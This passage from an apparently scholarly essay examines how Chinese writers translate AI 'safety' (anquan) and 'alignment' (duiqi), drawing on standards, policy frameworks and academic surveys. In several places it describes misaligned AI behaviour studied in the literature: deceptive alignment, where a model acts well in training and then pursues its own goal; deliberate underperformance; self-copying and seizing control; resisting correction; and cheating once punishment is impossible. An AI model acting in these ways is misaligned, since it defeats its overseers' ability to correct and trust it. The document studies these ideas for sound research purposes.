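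The "T" in GB/T 45654 marks the standard as a recommendation, but companies have good reason to comply. Public chatbots in China need to go through a filing process with the CAC, and the standard exists partly to support that process. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter requirements in such a competitive industry. Even if enforcement is loose, the filing process gives developers in China a practical reason to associate AI anquan with the internet regulator.

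### What word counts can show

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure what anquan means in policy documents. They collected official texts on AI from the United States, the European Union and China, dated 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, a US executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They used software and a custom dictionary of more than 200 policy terms to split the Chinese texts into words.

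The researchers then moved a window of 15 words through each set of texts and noted which terms appeared in it together. To see whether two terms, x and y, met more often than chance would predict, they used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] ÷ −log₂P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always appear together. The researchers linked terms that scored high enough, made exceptions to keep important terms such as "safety", and built a network for each of the three governments.

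Anquan appears 196 times in the Chinese texts. It links directly to about 29% of the other terms in the network, the highest share of any term (degree centrality 0.286). The term most closely associated with it is wending (稳定), "stability", at 0.242. In the EU texts, "safety" is most closely associated with "health", and in the American texts with "robustness". Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use similar words for fundamentally different things, and that anquan in China is in practice a synonym for maintaining social order.

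The study's own figures give that conclusion far too little support. "Safety" has the same degree centrality, 0.286, in the American and EU networks as anquan has in the Chinese one. Anquan ranks first in China because the other Chinese terms have fewer links. It scores no higher than "safety" even though it covers both "safety" and "security", which the study counts separately in English.

Guo and Zhang also describe anquan as the only bridge between technical and political terms. Betweenness, the usual measure of a bridge, is how often a term lies on the shortest path between two others. Anquan scores only 0.051, far below "algorithm" at 0.286 and "research and development" at 0.298.

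The link with stability rests on little text. Wending appears in 135 windows, 128 of which also contain anquan. But a single use of a word can fall into as many as 15 overlapping windows, so the 135 could come from as few as nine uses. The American link between safety and robustness is weaker still, and could come from a single use. Only about 6% of the windows that contain anquan also contain wending. Wending doesn't always refer to society, since the generative AI standard has a section on the stability of services, which is about backups.

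The dictionary also treated some compounds as single words. For example, anquan yishi (安全意识), "security awareness", has its own entry in the results. If it did the same with guojia anquan, the count for anquan would leave out the compound that most clearly gives it a security sense, and the study may have understated that connotation.

Counts like these can show which topics officials discuss near the word anquan, but not what readers think of when they see it. A reader may have seen the word many times in kitchens and on building sites before opening a policy document. Guo and Zhang studied texts, and the China Media Project questioned chatbots, but neither asked Chinese readers what "AI anquan" brings to mind. A simple survey could ask people for an example of an AI anquan problem before giving them any definition. Engineers, officials and students might well give different answers. Without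 such evidence, the claim that Chinese readers hear "security" is an inference from what they are likely to have read.

### Loss of control under the heading of anquan

The generative AI standard is about content, but TC260's governance framework covers a much wider set of risks. Version 2.0 keeps the earlier division between risks from the technology itself, such as insecure data, and risks from its use. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it adds a third class, "derivative" risks, to cover wider effects on society and the environment, such as job losses and heavy electricity use.

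The third class also includes loss of human control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes a warning that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humanity for control. AI anquan thus covers these scenarios as well as data protection, unemployment and people's emotional dependence on chatbots.

The TC260 framework of 2024 already listed AI that attempts "to seize control from humans", so this risk is less new than some accounts suggest. It was the last of the framework's ethical risks, after discrimination and changes in attitudes to employment and fertility. The framework also warned of threats to "ideological security", of "cognitive warfare" and of foreign countries cutting off supplies of chips. SESEC is right that the derivative class of risks is new. Geopolitechs reports that version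 1.0 had one too, but the 2024 text contains only the other two classes.

Loss of control is much more prominent in version 2.0. Preventing it is now part of a general principle and comes first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI. The suggested remedies include "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The earlier version proposed little beyond emergency measures for AI in important sectors.

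Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, told readers of the CAC's website that the new section goes beyond familiar topics such as "harmful content" and "cognitive confrontation". His remark shows what one Chinese specialist assumed his readers already associated with AI anquan. Both examples concern what people read and believe.

The newer meaning has not displaced the older one. Sheehan and Singer expect control of politically sensitive content to remain the main purpose of China's binding AI rules. They count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0, which is not binding, and say it is unclear how the Party ranks them. The list shows that officials regard loss of control as an anquan risk, but not how much money or attention they will give it.

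The Chinese term for loss of control, shikong (失控), is also ambiguous. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual study from Tsinghua University's centre for security and strategy (CISS), says that Chinese literature has no established definition of it for AI. Version 2.0 applies the idea both to AI escaping human control and to knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons getting out of control because terrorists can extract it from a model. In the second case, the model may be doing exactly what its user asks.

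The glossary proposes that an AI system is out of control if it fails to operate according to the goals humans intended, or if humans cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. The first condition is very broad and would cover a translation program that makes a bad mistake. The second is closer to what Western researchers usually mean, and would exclude the weapons case unless supervising a model includes controlling everyone who uses it.

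Chinese institutions have continued to use anquan in new AI documents in 2026. In June the financial regulator issued guidance on AI in banking and insurance whose title contains rengong zhineng anquan kaifa yingyong (人工智能安全开发应用). Anquan here probably modifies the words after it, giving "the safe development and application of AI", although "AI anquan" read alone would look like the name of a field. In July the government published a plan for international cooperation on AI that lists joint anquan governance as one of eight actions, alongside shared data and cheaper computing power.

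The most important of these documents may be a planned standard on basic anquan requirements for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The Standardization Administration approved work on it in July 2026, and the weekly bulletin calls it the world's first mandatory national standard on the subject. Agents can send emails and spend money, so a list of forbidden content would not be enough, and the drafters will have to define anquan for actions as well as words.

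## Duiqi: how alignment got its Chinese name

Chinese researchers generally treat alignment as one part of AI anquan. Their word for alignment, duiqi (对齐), has much less political history than anquan. Before writers applied duiqi to AI, it mostly meant putting things in a straight line.

### Duiqi before AI

The character dui (对) here means "match" or "set against", and qi (齐) means "even". Together they mean bringing edges into line, as when someone folds a letter so that the corners meet. The "align left" button in a word processor is zuo duiqi (左对齐). Qi describes the result of the action, so the verb normally implies that the action worked. Someone who tries and fails can say dui bu qi (对不齐), "can't get it even".

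English "align" had the same original meaning. *企业人工智能价值对齐* ("Value Alignment of AI in Companies"; Wang, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) traces it to a Middle French word for arranging things in a straight line, which later also came to mean correcting things and forming alliances. Duiqi lacks the alliance sense, so Chinese calls "non-aligned" countries bu jiemeng (不结盟, "not allied") and a character's alignment in Dungeons & Dragons its zhenying (阵营, "camp"). English readers may therefore wonder whose side an aligned AI is on, while duiqi is less likely to raise that question.

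Computational linguists already used duiqi as a technical term. In machine translation, it means pairing the words or sentences of a text with their counterparts in another language, such as "tea" with cha (茶). Xiong (2023) warns in *Large Language Model Alignment*, a survey written in Chinese, that people outside the field of AI alignment could easily confuse the two meanings. Comparing them is also slightly misleading, because AI alignment has to change the machine, while pairing words leaves both texts unchanged.

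Business researchers used duiqi to mean fitting a company's information systems to its strategy. According to Wang and colleagues, early studies treated this fit as a fairly stable state and measured it at a single moment. Later researchers noticed that strategies and technologies keep changing, so they also studied a company's ability to stay aligned.

English-speaking offices use "aligned" more casually. In a comment under Language Log's *Alignment* (2025), a tech worker recalls raising a concern with a manager, who answered, "I am totally aligned with you". Chinese office workers reportedly use duiqi in much the same way, to mean getting colleagues to agree. Only dated examples could show whether this office use is older than the AI sense.

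### The earliest dated uses for AI

The earliest dated Chinese use found is in Xiong's survey, which appeared at a computational linguistics conference in August 2023, about eight months after the release of ChatGPT. There were certainly earlier uses, because Xiong reports that writers were already using duiqi, AI duiqi and jiazhi duiqi (价值对齐, "value alignment") interchangeably. Some Chinese writers also used renji duiqi (人机对齐, "human-machine alignment").

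Xiong found each of these terms incomplete except AI duiqi. Duiqi alone could be mistaken for the machine translation term. Jiazhi duiqi specifies what to align but leaves out AI. Renji duiqi includes humans and machines but doesn't specify what about them should match, or which should adapt to the other. He settled on AI duiqi for the field and "LLM duiqi" for work on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

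Xiong's history also differs from Language Log's, which credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with the English term and cites a talk he gave in 2016. Xiong credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with naming the "value alignment problem" in 2014. Xiong's survey mentions Yudkowsky mainly for his older goal of youhao de AI (友好的AI), "friendly AI".

Ji, Qiu and colleagues at Peking University published a Chinese survey, *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment*, at the same conference series in July 2024. It refers readers to a longer version that they had put online in October 2023. The survey's Chinese title has only duiqi where the English one has "AI Alignment". Perhaps they no longer worried that computational linguists would associate the word with translation, though they may simply have wanted a short title.

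The reference list in Wang and colleagues' review gives a rough picture of how the term spread. It contains 23 Chinese works, 12 of which have duiqi in the title. The oldest of the 12 appeared in a computing journal in September 2023, and none of the four Chinese works from before 2023 has the word in its title. Duiqi then appeared in article titles in ethics, law and media journals in 2024, and in a psychology journal in 2025. The list is biased evidence, because a review of value alignment will mostly cite papers that use the term and could miss older ones that called the subject something else.

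For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) looked for public statements by Chinese experts and officials. They first searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, which led them to add duiqi as a search term. But the word "alignment" appears in none of the statements from China that they quote in English. The speakers talk about AI that deceives people, copies itself or suddenly becomes far more intelligent. The search was not systematic, so it is weak evidence of how common the word was, but it does show that Chinese experts could discuss these dangers without it.

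### What other words would have suggested

Ji and colleagues define alignment as making an AI system's behaviour yizhi (一致), "consistent", with human intentions and values. Xiong's definition also uses yizhi. Both definitions use the word to explain duiqi, not replace it, but Ji and colleagues once call work on human values yizhixing yanjiu (一致性研究), "consistency research". They may have been translating "alignment" from an English draft and chosen a different word that time.

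Wang and colleagues use jiaozhun (校准), "calibration", for the continual adjustment that alignment requires. They also compare duiqi with several near-synonyms from management research. Any of these words could have become the field's name.

| Word | Usual meaning | What it would have suggested |
|---|---|---|
| yizhi (一致) | consistent, unanimous | The AI and the humans agree, however that came about |
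| jiaozhun (校准) | calibrate | Technicians regularly check a device against a known standard |
| qihe (契合) or pipei (匹配) | fit, match | The two suit each other, perhaps without either changing |
| xietiao (协调) | coordinate | Several parties arrange their actions to avoid conflict |

Yizhi would have been the most political choice, because Communist Party members are expected to baochi yizhi (保持一致), "stay consistent", with the central leadership. A field called "AI yizhi" might therefore have sounded like a call for obedience. Ji and colleagues do use baochi yizhi when they ask whom AI should be aligned with, apparently without any political meaning.

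Jiaozhun ("calibration") would have made it clearer that the work never ends, since instruments drift and need checking again. But technicians calibrate a scale against an agreed standard, the kilogram, and there is no agreed standard for human values. Machine-learning engineers also use "calibration" to describe how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, such as whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

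There is little evidence of a different term in Taiwan or Hong Kong. WordUp's *alignment*, an entry in a Taiwanese dictionary for learners of English, gives pailie (排列), "arrangement", with teeth and fence posts as examples, but this is the ordinary physical sense, not the AI one. Taiwan differs more obviously in its term for AI, which is rengong zhihui (人工智慧) rather than the mainland's rengong zhineng. Duiqi is written 對齊 in traditional characters.

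### Duiqi and the three tests

Duiqi does well on the first test, whether the Chinese keeps the English definition. It keeps the idea of matching a target, and it covers both senses in English, where definitions disagree about whether alignment is an activity or a property. Ji and colleagues use duiqi as a verb for what engineers do to a model. They also use it for a property that systems have, as in duiqi du (对齐度), "degree of alignment", and in describing systems that become "more and more duiqi".

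Duiqi doesn't specify who should match whom. Chinese writers often say that A yu (与) B duiqi, "A lines up with B", which could describe two equals. They can show a direction with xiang (向), "towards", and Wang and colleagues use it in both directions. They say AI aligns towards people by learning from feedback, and people align towards AI when companies train employees to understand it and work with it. Most English-speaking safety researchers would probably call the second staff training rather than alignment. Like "alignment", duiqi also doesn't specify whose values count.

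The second test is what else a word suggests. Duiqi sounds technical and politically neutral, which is partly luck, because the related word kanqi (看齐) does not. Kanqi shares the character qi and literally means "look and get even", as soldiers do when they straighten a row. The Party tells its members to kanqi with the leadership, which official translations call keeping "in alignment with the central Party leadership". If Chinese writers had called the field "AI kanqi", readers would have thought of political loyalty straight away.

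This neutrality is also a drawback, because duiqi suggests neither danger nor ethics. Xiong brings in ethics by pairing zhi (智), "intelligence", with shan (善), "goodness", and arguing that AI development has to combine them. He associates value alignment with goodness, but a reader couldn't infer that from duiqi itself, since a model that does exactly what a criminal wants is also lined up with the criminal.

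Duiqi does worse on the third test, whether a reader can misread the word in a sentence. Duiqi moxing (对齐模型) can mean "to align a model" or "an aligned model". When Xiong introduces his chapter on evaluating duiqi moxing, he means models that have been through alignment. A newcomer could think this means the problem is solved and only quality control remains, especially since the verb itself suggests success.

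Xiong sometimes writes as if alignment were a routine repair. He proposes that if an AGI system fails its safety tests, it should get no licence until its developer has carried out duiqi xiufu (对齐修复), "alignment repair". But he also says that alignment may be far harder than making AI more capable, and that the field is still at a pre-scientific stage.

Other specialists don't seem to think of alignment as finished either. Ji and colleagues describe a cycle that starts with "forward alignment", in which developers train a system to meet some basic requirements. In "backward alignment", evaluators check how well it meets them in practice, regulators make rules, and both can revise the requirements for the next round of training. A journalist who sees only the phrase duiqi moxing in a headline is more likely to think that alignment is finished.

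### Misalignment, deceptive alignment and superalignment

Most technical terms built on "alignment" keep duiqi in Chinese. "Misalignment" is the exception, with at least four published translations. One comes from traeai's *什么是 AI Alignment* ("What Is AI Alignment"), a page on an AI news site and a weak source for how specialists write.

| English | Chinese | Word for word | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
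| misalignment, misaligned | wei duiqi (未对齐) | not, or not yet, lined up | Xiong; Ji and colleagues |
| | bu duiqi (不对齐) | not lined up | Xiong; Ji and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
| | duiqi shibai (对齐失败) | lining-up failure | Ji and colleagues |
| | cuowei (错位) | wrong position | traeai |
| deceptive alignment | qipianxing duiqi (欺骗性对齐) | deceptive lining-up | Xiong; Ji and colleagues |
| superalignment | chaoji duiqi (超级对齐) | super lining-up | Xiong; Ji and colleagues |
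| | chao duiqi (超对齐) | super lining-up | Ji and colleagues |

The Chinese terms for "misalignment" give different impressions of what went wrong. Wei often means "not yet", so wei duiqi can sound like work that is still to be done. That is a mild description of an AGI that pursues its own goals against its makers' wishes, which is one of the things Xiong uses the term for. Duiqi shibai makes clear that somebody tried and failed. Ji and colleagues treat the two terms as equivalent and call misalignment one of the most prominent causes of harm from AI.

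Cuowei is closest to the English "mis-", because it means that something is in the wrong place. But it doesn't contain duiqi, so a newcomer would not recognise it as the opposite. The traeai page uses it in daili cuowei (代理错位), apparently for "agentic misalignment", meaning harmful behaviour by AI agents. Daili can also mean "proxy", which makes the phrase even harder to guess.

"Deceptive alignment" is confusing in either language, because the system it describes is not aligned. In Xiong's explanation, a model develops a goal during training that differs from the one its designers are training it for. It also infers that they will modify it if it performs badly on their goal, which would stop it from achieving its own. So it behaves well until training ends, and then pursues its own goal. The literal Chinese works fairly well here, since two edges can look even from the front when they are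 not.

Ji and colleagues use the same Chinese term more loosely. Their examples include digital organisms that evolved to reproduce more slowly during tests, and language models that sometimes give worse answers than they could. Neither requires a hidden long-term plan. Both surveys use the same characters, so the Chinese wording can't explain the difference.

"Superalignment" was OpenAI's name for its project on controlling AI more intelligent than people. In Chinese, as in English, a newcomer could take it to mean exceptionally good alignment. Ji and colleagues use chaoji duiqi for a proposed solution, building an automated researcher of roughly human ability to work on alignment. On the next page they use chao duiqi for the problem itself, which is how people can guide the training of systems that surpass them. They probably used two terms because nobody had standardised the translation,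 not because each term had its own established meaning.

### The narrow and broad senses

Both "alignment" and duiqi can refer to two different things. In the narrow sense, alignment is a stage of training that gets a chatbot to follow instructions and avoid offensive or harmful answers. In the broad sense, it means ensuring that a very capable system, including one that could resist correction, has safe goals.

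The usual method in the narrow sense is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ji and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of good answers.
2. People compare pairs of its answers, and developers use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them.
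3. Developers adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores.

Leaving out an optional term, step 3 tries to make this quantity as large as possible, averaged over many questions x and answers y:

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives answer y to question x, and π₀ is the same probability before this step. The second term penalizes moving too far from the earlier model, and β sets its strength. The penalty helps stop the model from finding strange answers that score well without being good.

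The model therefore "lines up" with a score learned from people's choices. Xiong calls these preferences a stand-in for human values and asks whether improving the stand-in brings a model closer to those values.

He also separates waibu duiqi (外部对齐), "outer alignment", where the training goal matches human values, from neibu duiqi (内部对齐), "inner alignment", where the model actually pursues that goal. He borrows a comparison with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants, although many people choose not to have children. On his account, human feedback deals only with outer alignment, so a model can go through duiqi in the narrow sense without being aligned in the broad sense.

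Xiong says that AI duiqi covers both present-day language models and future AGI. He lists 13 problems for the field, from avoiding harmful side effects to building machines that let people correct them. He divides evaluation into checking language models for problems such as false statements and bias, and testing for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could obtain money and computing power and use them to copy itself. He predicted that evaluation would shift from the former towards the latter.

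Ji and colleagues also cover both senses, and they include laws and company rules in the field under "backward alignment". They still distinguish alignment from AI anquan as a whole. They treat a terrorist's use of AI to design a weapon as a problem of anquan but not of duiqi, because the danger comes from the user and not from a failure of alignment.

In these surveys, the meaning of duiqi usually depends on the grammar. When engineers duiqi a language model, or a model "has not had duiqi training", the word has the narrow, practical sense. When AI duiqi names a research field, it usually includes the broad sense. Two surveys are a small sample, and both were written by specialists who know the English literature well. Counting uses in Chinese news reports and company documents would better show what most readers encounter, and the narrow sense would probably be much more common there.

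Wang and colleagues use the word in a sense far removed from worries about superhuman AI. Their history of the idea mentions early warnings about powerful systems with the wrong goals, but they define alignment for companies as keeping AI systems consistent with an organisation's rules and with what its employees, customers and shareholders want, while achieving the organisation's strategic goals. Their examples include fair recruitment software and staff who trust an algorithm's decisions. This is close to the older business meaning of duiqi, fitting technology to strategy, with ethics added. A manager who already knew that meaning would have little reason to suspect that others use the word for controlling a machine more intelligent than its makers.

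## Value alignment and the question of whose values

Jiazhi duiqi, "value alignment", at least specifies what a machine should match, which duiqi alone does not. People with no interest in training methods also use the term. Wang and colleagues' review of value alignment in companies cites an article on how company law could promote it and another that links it to dialogue between civilisations.

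### What jiazhi and jiazhiguan suggest

Jiazhi (价值) means "value" or "worth", in economics as well as ethics. Marx's "surplus value", for example, is shengyu jiazhi (剩余价值). In English the plural "values" usually means moral ones, but Chinese nouns don't change in the plural, so renlei jiazhi (人类价值) can mean "human values" or "human worth". The economic sense comes up easily in a management journal, where Wang and colleagues discuss both aligning AI with values and its place in a company's "value chain".

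Adding guan (观), "view", gives jiazhiguan (价值观), which means what a person or group considers good or important. Some researchers, including the psychologists Jin Shaoxiong and Liu Chao (2025), therefore translate "value alignment" as jiazhiguan duiqi (价值观对齐). Jin and Liu call value alignment one of the core problems of AI safety and want to base AI design on psychological theories of how people form values. Wang and colleagues complain that having two translations makes it harder to develop the concept in China.

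Jiazhiguan avoids the economic sense but has other associations. Some are domestic, as when people say that a couple's sanguan (三观), their "three views" of the world, life and values, don't match. The most prominent official association is with shehuizhuyi hexin jiazhiguan (社会主义核心价值观), "core socialist values", a list of twelve that includes prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendliness. The generative AI standard lists violations of these values as its first group of risks. Liu Weibing (2024), of Fudan University's School of Marxism, counts jiazhiguan shentou (价值观渗透), "infiltration of values", among the ideological risks of the AI age. Someone who mostly reads such work might take jiazhiguan duiqi for a branch of political education.

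However, an author's choice between the two words doesn't reliably show what the author means. Wang and colleagues sort existing definitions into two groups. The first defines alignment as getting a system's goals to match what people really intend or prefer, and the second as making the system follow defensible ethical principles, rights or rules. They put Jin and Liu in the first group, although "jiazhiguan" sounds more like the second. Yan Kunru, who writes "jiazhi duiqi", is in the second.

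### The Western history behind the term

Wang and colleagues begin their history with Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that a machine's goals must accurately reflect human intentions. They then turn to Yudkowsky, who argued in 2008 that greater ability could magnify the harm from badly set goals, and Steve Omohundro, who argued the same year that highly intelligent systems might seek resources in ways that conflict with human interests. They mention Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* only in a bracketed reference.

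The review then discusses solutions. In 2015, Stuart Russell and others proposed a research programme for "robust and beneficial" AI, and a 2016 paper proposed machines that work out what people want by observing and cooperating with them. In 2019, Russell argued that a machine might work exactly as designed and still pursue goals fundamentally different from human ones. In 2020, the philosopher Iason Gabriel moved the question from goals to values, asking what AI should align with when people's values conflict. According to the review, value alignment became a central topic in AI ethics only after that. The earliest Chinese studies it mentions are from 2023.

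Other Chinese authors rely on many of the same people. Two philosophy papers discussed below both quote Wiener's warning, describe Bostrom's proposed solutions and take their definition of the problem from the American writer Brian Christian. His book *The Alignment Problem* appeared in Chinese in 2023 as *Renji duiqi* (人机对齐), "human-machine alignment", one of the terms Xiong had found incomplete.

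The Western literature on dangerous AI did enter Chinese along with the term jiazhi duiqi, but readers may get a mild version of it. The management review describes Yudkowsky and Bostrom as early authors who warned of "systemic risk" and potential harm. It doesn't mention human extinction, probably because it is for people who study companies. The term isn't the reason for the omission, since other Chinese authors use jiazhi duiqi and discuss human survival on the same page.

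### From alignment to symbiosis

Xia Yonghong, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University, proposes replacing value alignment with jiazhi gongsheng (价值共生), "value symbiosis", in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He describes value alignment as a one-way process in which designers make a single machine ethics match a single human ethics. He repeats the existing objections that people disagree about values even within one society and that values change over time. He also repeats the objection that alignment could strengthen the dominant values, which he says are often those of white, middle-class Western men, or give more power to whoever operates the machine.

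His main argument is about technology and has four steps.

1. A machine needs common sense to act on human values, and much of that is skill nobody has written down, such as how far to stand from a stranger in a lift or how to move while nursing a patient.
2. It also has to know which facts matter at a given moment. In a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a robot has to fetch a battery from a room with a time bomb, and wheels out the trolley that holds both. A second robot can predict the results of its actions, but it is still working through trivial ones when the bomb explodes. A third is busy separating the relevant results from the irrelevant ones.
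3. Humans cope because they have bodies with needs, so some things matter to them. A machine would need a vulnerable body too.
4. A machine like that would develop its own values, and these might be hostile to people.

Xia concludes that the problem would then be how to live with such machines, and he offers two principles. The first is mutual benefit, which he would achieve by keeping humans and machines from competing for the same things. For example, machines could be made to prefer deserts, or they could lay bricks while people write poetry. Each side should also depend on the other, with machines processing data and people producing electricity.

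The second principle is mutual recognition, which means that humans and machines should each accept that the other has value in itself. Xia points out that people also fight over religion and ideology, so shared material interests would not be enough to keep the peace. He thinks mutual recognition would require machines to have a capacity for empathy and some shared experience of the world.

The biggest problem is that these remedies look like forms of alignment themselves. Designers have to build a machine that likes deserts, feels empathy and doesn't generate its own electricity. If they can do that, they can shape its values after all, and if they can't, the two principles are only hopes. Xia also says the machine must not become more general than humans, which comes close to saying that nobody should build a superintelligence.

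Xia also uses "value alignment" more narrowly than is usual in English. He limits it to cases where a machine is too stupid to understand what people want, and he counts Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence that turns all available resources into paperclips as one of them. In his view, this machine has failed to grasp the unspoken part of its instructions. But a machine could understand that nobody wanted this and carry on, because its only goal is to make paperclips. Xia knows that a machine might understand people and ignore them, but he classes this as a problem of symbiosis. A reader who learned the term from him would think that value alignment excludes the case that most worries Western safety researchers.

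Xia takes the idea of human-machine symbiosis from the American computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who wrote about it in 1960. He also cites a 2024 paper in English that recommends "symbiosis, not alignment" to liberal democracies. The idea is therefore not distinctively Chinese, although Xia's phrase for "harmonious symbiosis", hexie gongsheng (和谐共生), is familiar from official slogans about people and nature. Xia doesn't choose between alignment and symbiosis, because he thinks they suit different stages of technology.

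### Values that flow from machines to people

In *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, Sun and Wang (2026) worry that people will end up aligning with AI. They call this nixiang jiazhi duiqi (逆向价值对齐), "reverse value alignment", and blame it on three mistakes: treating humans as the only party that counts, treating technology as neutral, and believing that people can fully control systems they can't explain.

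They describe three stages, none of which requires the machine to intend anything. The first is deception, in which a model seems to share human values and people stop checking, sometimes because a company has exaggerated how ethical its product is. Next, people give up "value sovereignty" by adapting their language and thinking to the machine, for example by phrasing questions the way it handles best. In the last stage, "reverse colonisation", society favours whatever AI can calculate and neglects the rest.

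Sun and Wang base their case partly on the word duiqi. They say the concept has structural balance built into it, and that value alignment implies recognising AI as a subject in its own right. They suggest setting "value" aside for a while to concentrate on "alignment". This is the clearest case so far of the Chinese word influencing an argument, since A yu B duiqi can describe two equals. An English-speaking author could make a similar point about "alignment", though, so the Chinese word may have made the argument easier to make without causing it.

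Their solution is a "dual-subject" structure in which people treat AI as an equal in principle. Society could supervise AI and even punish it. AI should have a body so that it can learn values through experience, as people do. It should also have a limited life, with caps on its abilities, resources and influence. Its performance might decline on a schedule until it stopped working.

This equality is strange, since one side decides when the other wears out. Calling AI an equal could also make things worse if the danger is that people defer to it too much.

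There is also little evidence that reverse alignment is happening. Sun and Wang cite a study that found no significant difference between people's moral attitudes to deception by AI and by humans, but that doesn't show that AI has deceived anyone or changed their values. Learning to phrase questions for a chatbot isn't evidence of changed values either, just as learning to use a search engine wasn't. Sun and Wang concede that nobody has established whether AI has values, and that reverse alignment is still hard to see. A study that measured people's values before and after months of using a chatbot would be a much better test.

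### Natural justice as the goal

Xia doubts that designers can or should give machines one set of human values, as do Sun and Wang. Gan and Peng (2026), in *The goal of AI value alignment*, think designers can, and that the right choice is ziran zhengyi (自然正义), "natural justice". They first rule out the user's instructions, preferences and personal values, and then the values of any particular community, which leaves the values all humanity agrees on. Among these they choose natural justice, which they call the only moral law that really exists.

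Lawyers use the same term, in Chinese and in English, for rules such as the right to a fair hearing. Gan and Peng mean something quite different, which they base on the work of the game theorist Ken Binmore. They treat similar encounters that share any participant as rounds of one long game with no fixed end. Each player follows these rules:

- In the first round, cooperate.
- In later rounds, cooperate if nobody broke the rules last time.
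- If another player broke them, refuse to cooperate this time.
- If you broke them yourself, make amends by cooperating, whatever the others did.

Cooperation also has to be fair. If u is what a player gets from cooperating and d is what the player would have had without cooperating, the weighted gain w(u − d) must be the same for everyone. The weight w makes different players' gains comparable.

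Gan and Peng take three ways of choosing a goal from Gabriel and say that all three lead to natural justice.

The first is to look for a consensus across cultures. They find cooperation in Mozi's advice to love others as oneself, reciprocity in Confucius's advice to repay kindness with kindness, and making amends in the *Book of Changes*. They admit that scholars disagree about whether Confucius's "others" included ordinary people, and choose the reading that includes them.

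The second is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. The third is a vote.

Gan and Peng predict that natural justice would win the vote, but nobody held the vote or asked people what they would choose. They base the prediction on their earlier argument that natural justice is the most likely consensus, so the third method adds nothing to the first.

They raise the most serious objection themselves, by asking whether AI would still follow natural justice if it became so powerful that humans could no longer affect the outcome. Their rules rely on punishment. In a simple two-player version, cheating once doesn't pay if

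g ≤ pL

where g is the gain from cheating, L is the loss from being punished in the next round and p is the chance that there will be a next round. If humans can't hurt the machine, L is zero and any gain is enough to make cheating worthwhile. Designers could try to make the machine value natural justice for its own sake, but that is the original alignment problem.

The question of whose values count also applies to choosing the weights. The weights determine how much each side gets, so whoever chooses them largely decides what is fair. Gan and Peng say that culture sets the weights in human societies, but they leave open how to set them in a society that includes AI.

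### Does "value" mean state-approved values?

The documented uses of jiazhi duiqi give only limited support for reading it as a polite name for making AI follow the Party line, as a Western reader who knows about Chinese censorship might.

The most authoritative use of "value alignment" is in version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which Tsinghua CISS quotes in its glossary. A principle on preventing loss of control lists value alignment with "technological safeguards" and "collaborative governance" as parts of trustworthy AI. The principle aims to prevent risks to humanity's survival and keep AI "always under human control". The passage doesn't specify whose values. The context suggests human intentions in general, though officials could later read their own list of values into it. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin Yuchen, 2025) reports that the government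 drafted the framework with research organisations and leading companies, so the phrase may have come from specialists.

A draft that Liu Chao (2023) wrote for *Guangming Daily*, a Party newspaper, also presents "values alignment" as a way to avoid catastrophic consequences from strong AI. The draft is dated 8 June 2023, two months before Xiong's survey. Only an English version is available, but the Chinese term was presumably jiazhiguan duiqi. Liu notes that the published article was significantly different, and comparing the two would show whether the published version kept the warning.

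Research from a company laboratory fits the ethical sense better. *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* (Yi and Xie, 2023) uses the term daode jiazhiguan duiqi (道德价值观对齐), "moral values alignment", and discusses the values and biases built into large models. But Yi and Xie work at Microsoft Research Asia, so their usage may not be typical of Chinese companies.

The clearest link to state-approved values is in *A Comparative Study of Value Alignment in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by Hu and Yan, two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and the Chinese company Baidu's Ernie Bot 4.0 the top ten international news stories of each year from 2012 to 2023, prompted the models with different sets of values, and collected 720 commentaries. Ernie Bot's own values were closer to those that "mainstream"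 China promotes. GPT-4 Turbo was better at alignment in what they call performance mode, which presumably means expressing whatever values the prompt asked for. Hu and Yan therefore use jiazhi duiqi partly to mean agreement with a country's official outlook, and they introduce the subject as affecting the survival of human society.

The academic debate is less political than its setting might suggest. Sun works in the student affairs department of his university's Party committee, and his research funding includes a project on Xi Jinping's thought on culture. Yet he and Wang never mention core socialist values in their paper, and they warn that insisting on uniform values leads to "value hegemony". Gan and Peng published their article in a journal under China's official science association, but they reject the values of any single community as a goal, which would seem to exclude national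 values. Their phrase for values shared by all humanity resembles Xi's "common values of humanity", quan renlei gongtong jiazhi (全人类共同价值), but they cite Gabriel and a set of American AI principles for it.

Value alignment (jiazhi duiqi) may be more political in practice than as a term. A company that trains its chatbot to pass the tests in the generative AI standard is aligning it with state-approved values, whatever its engineers call the work. This is an inference from the standard's rules and doesn't show what Chinese authors mean by jiazhi duiqi.

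### "Human values" in English

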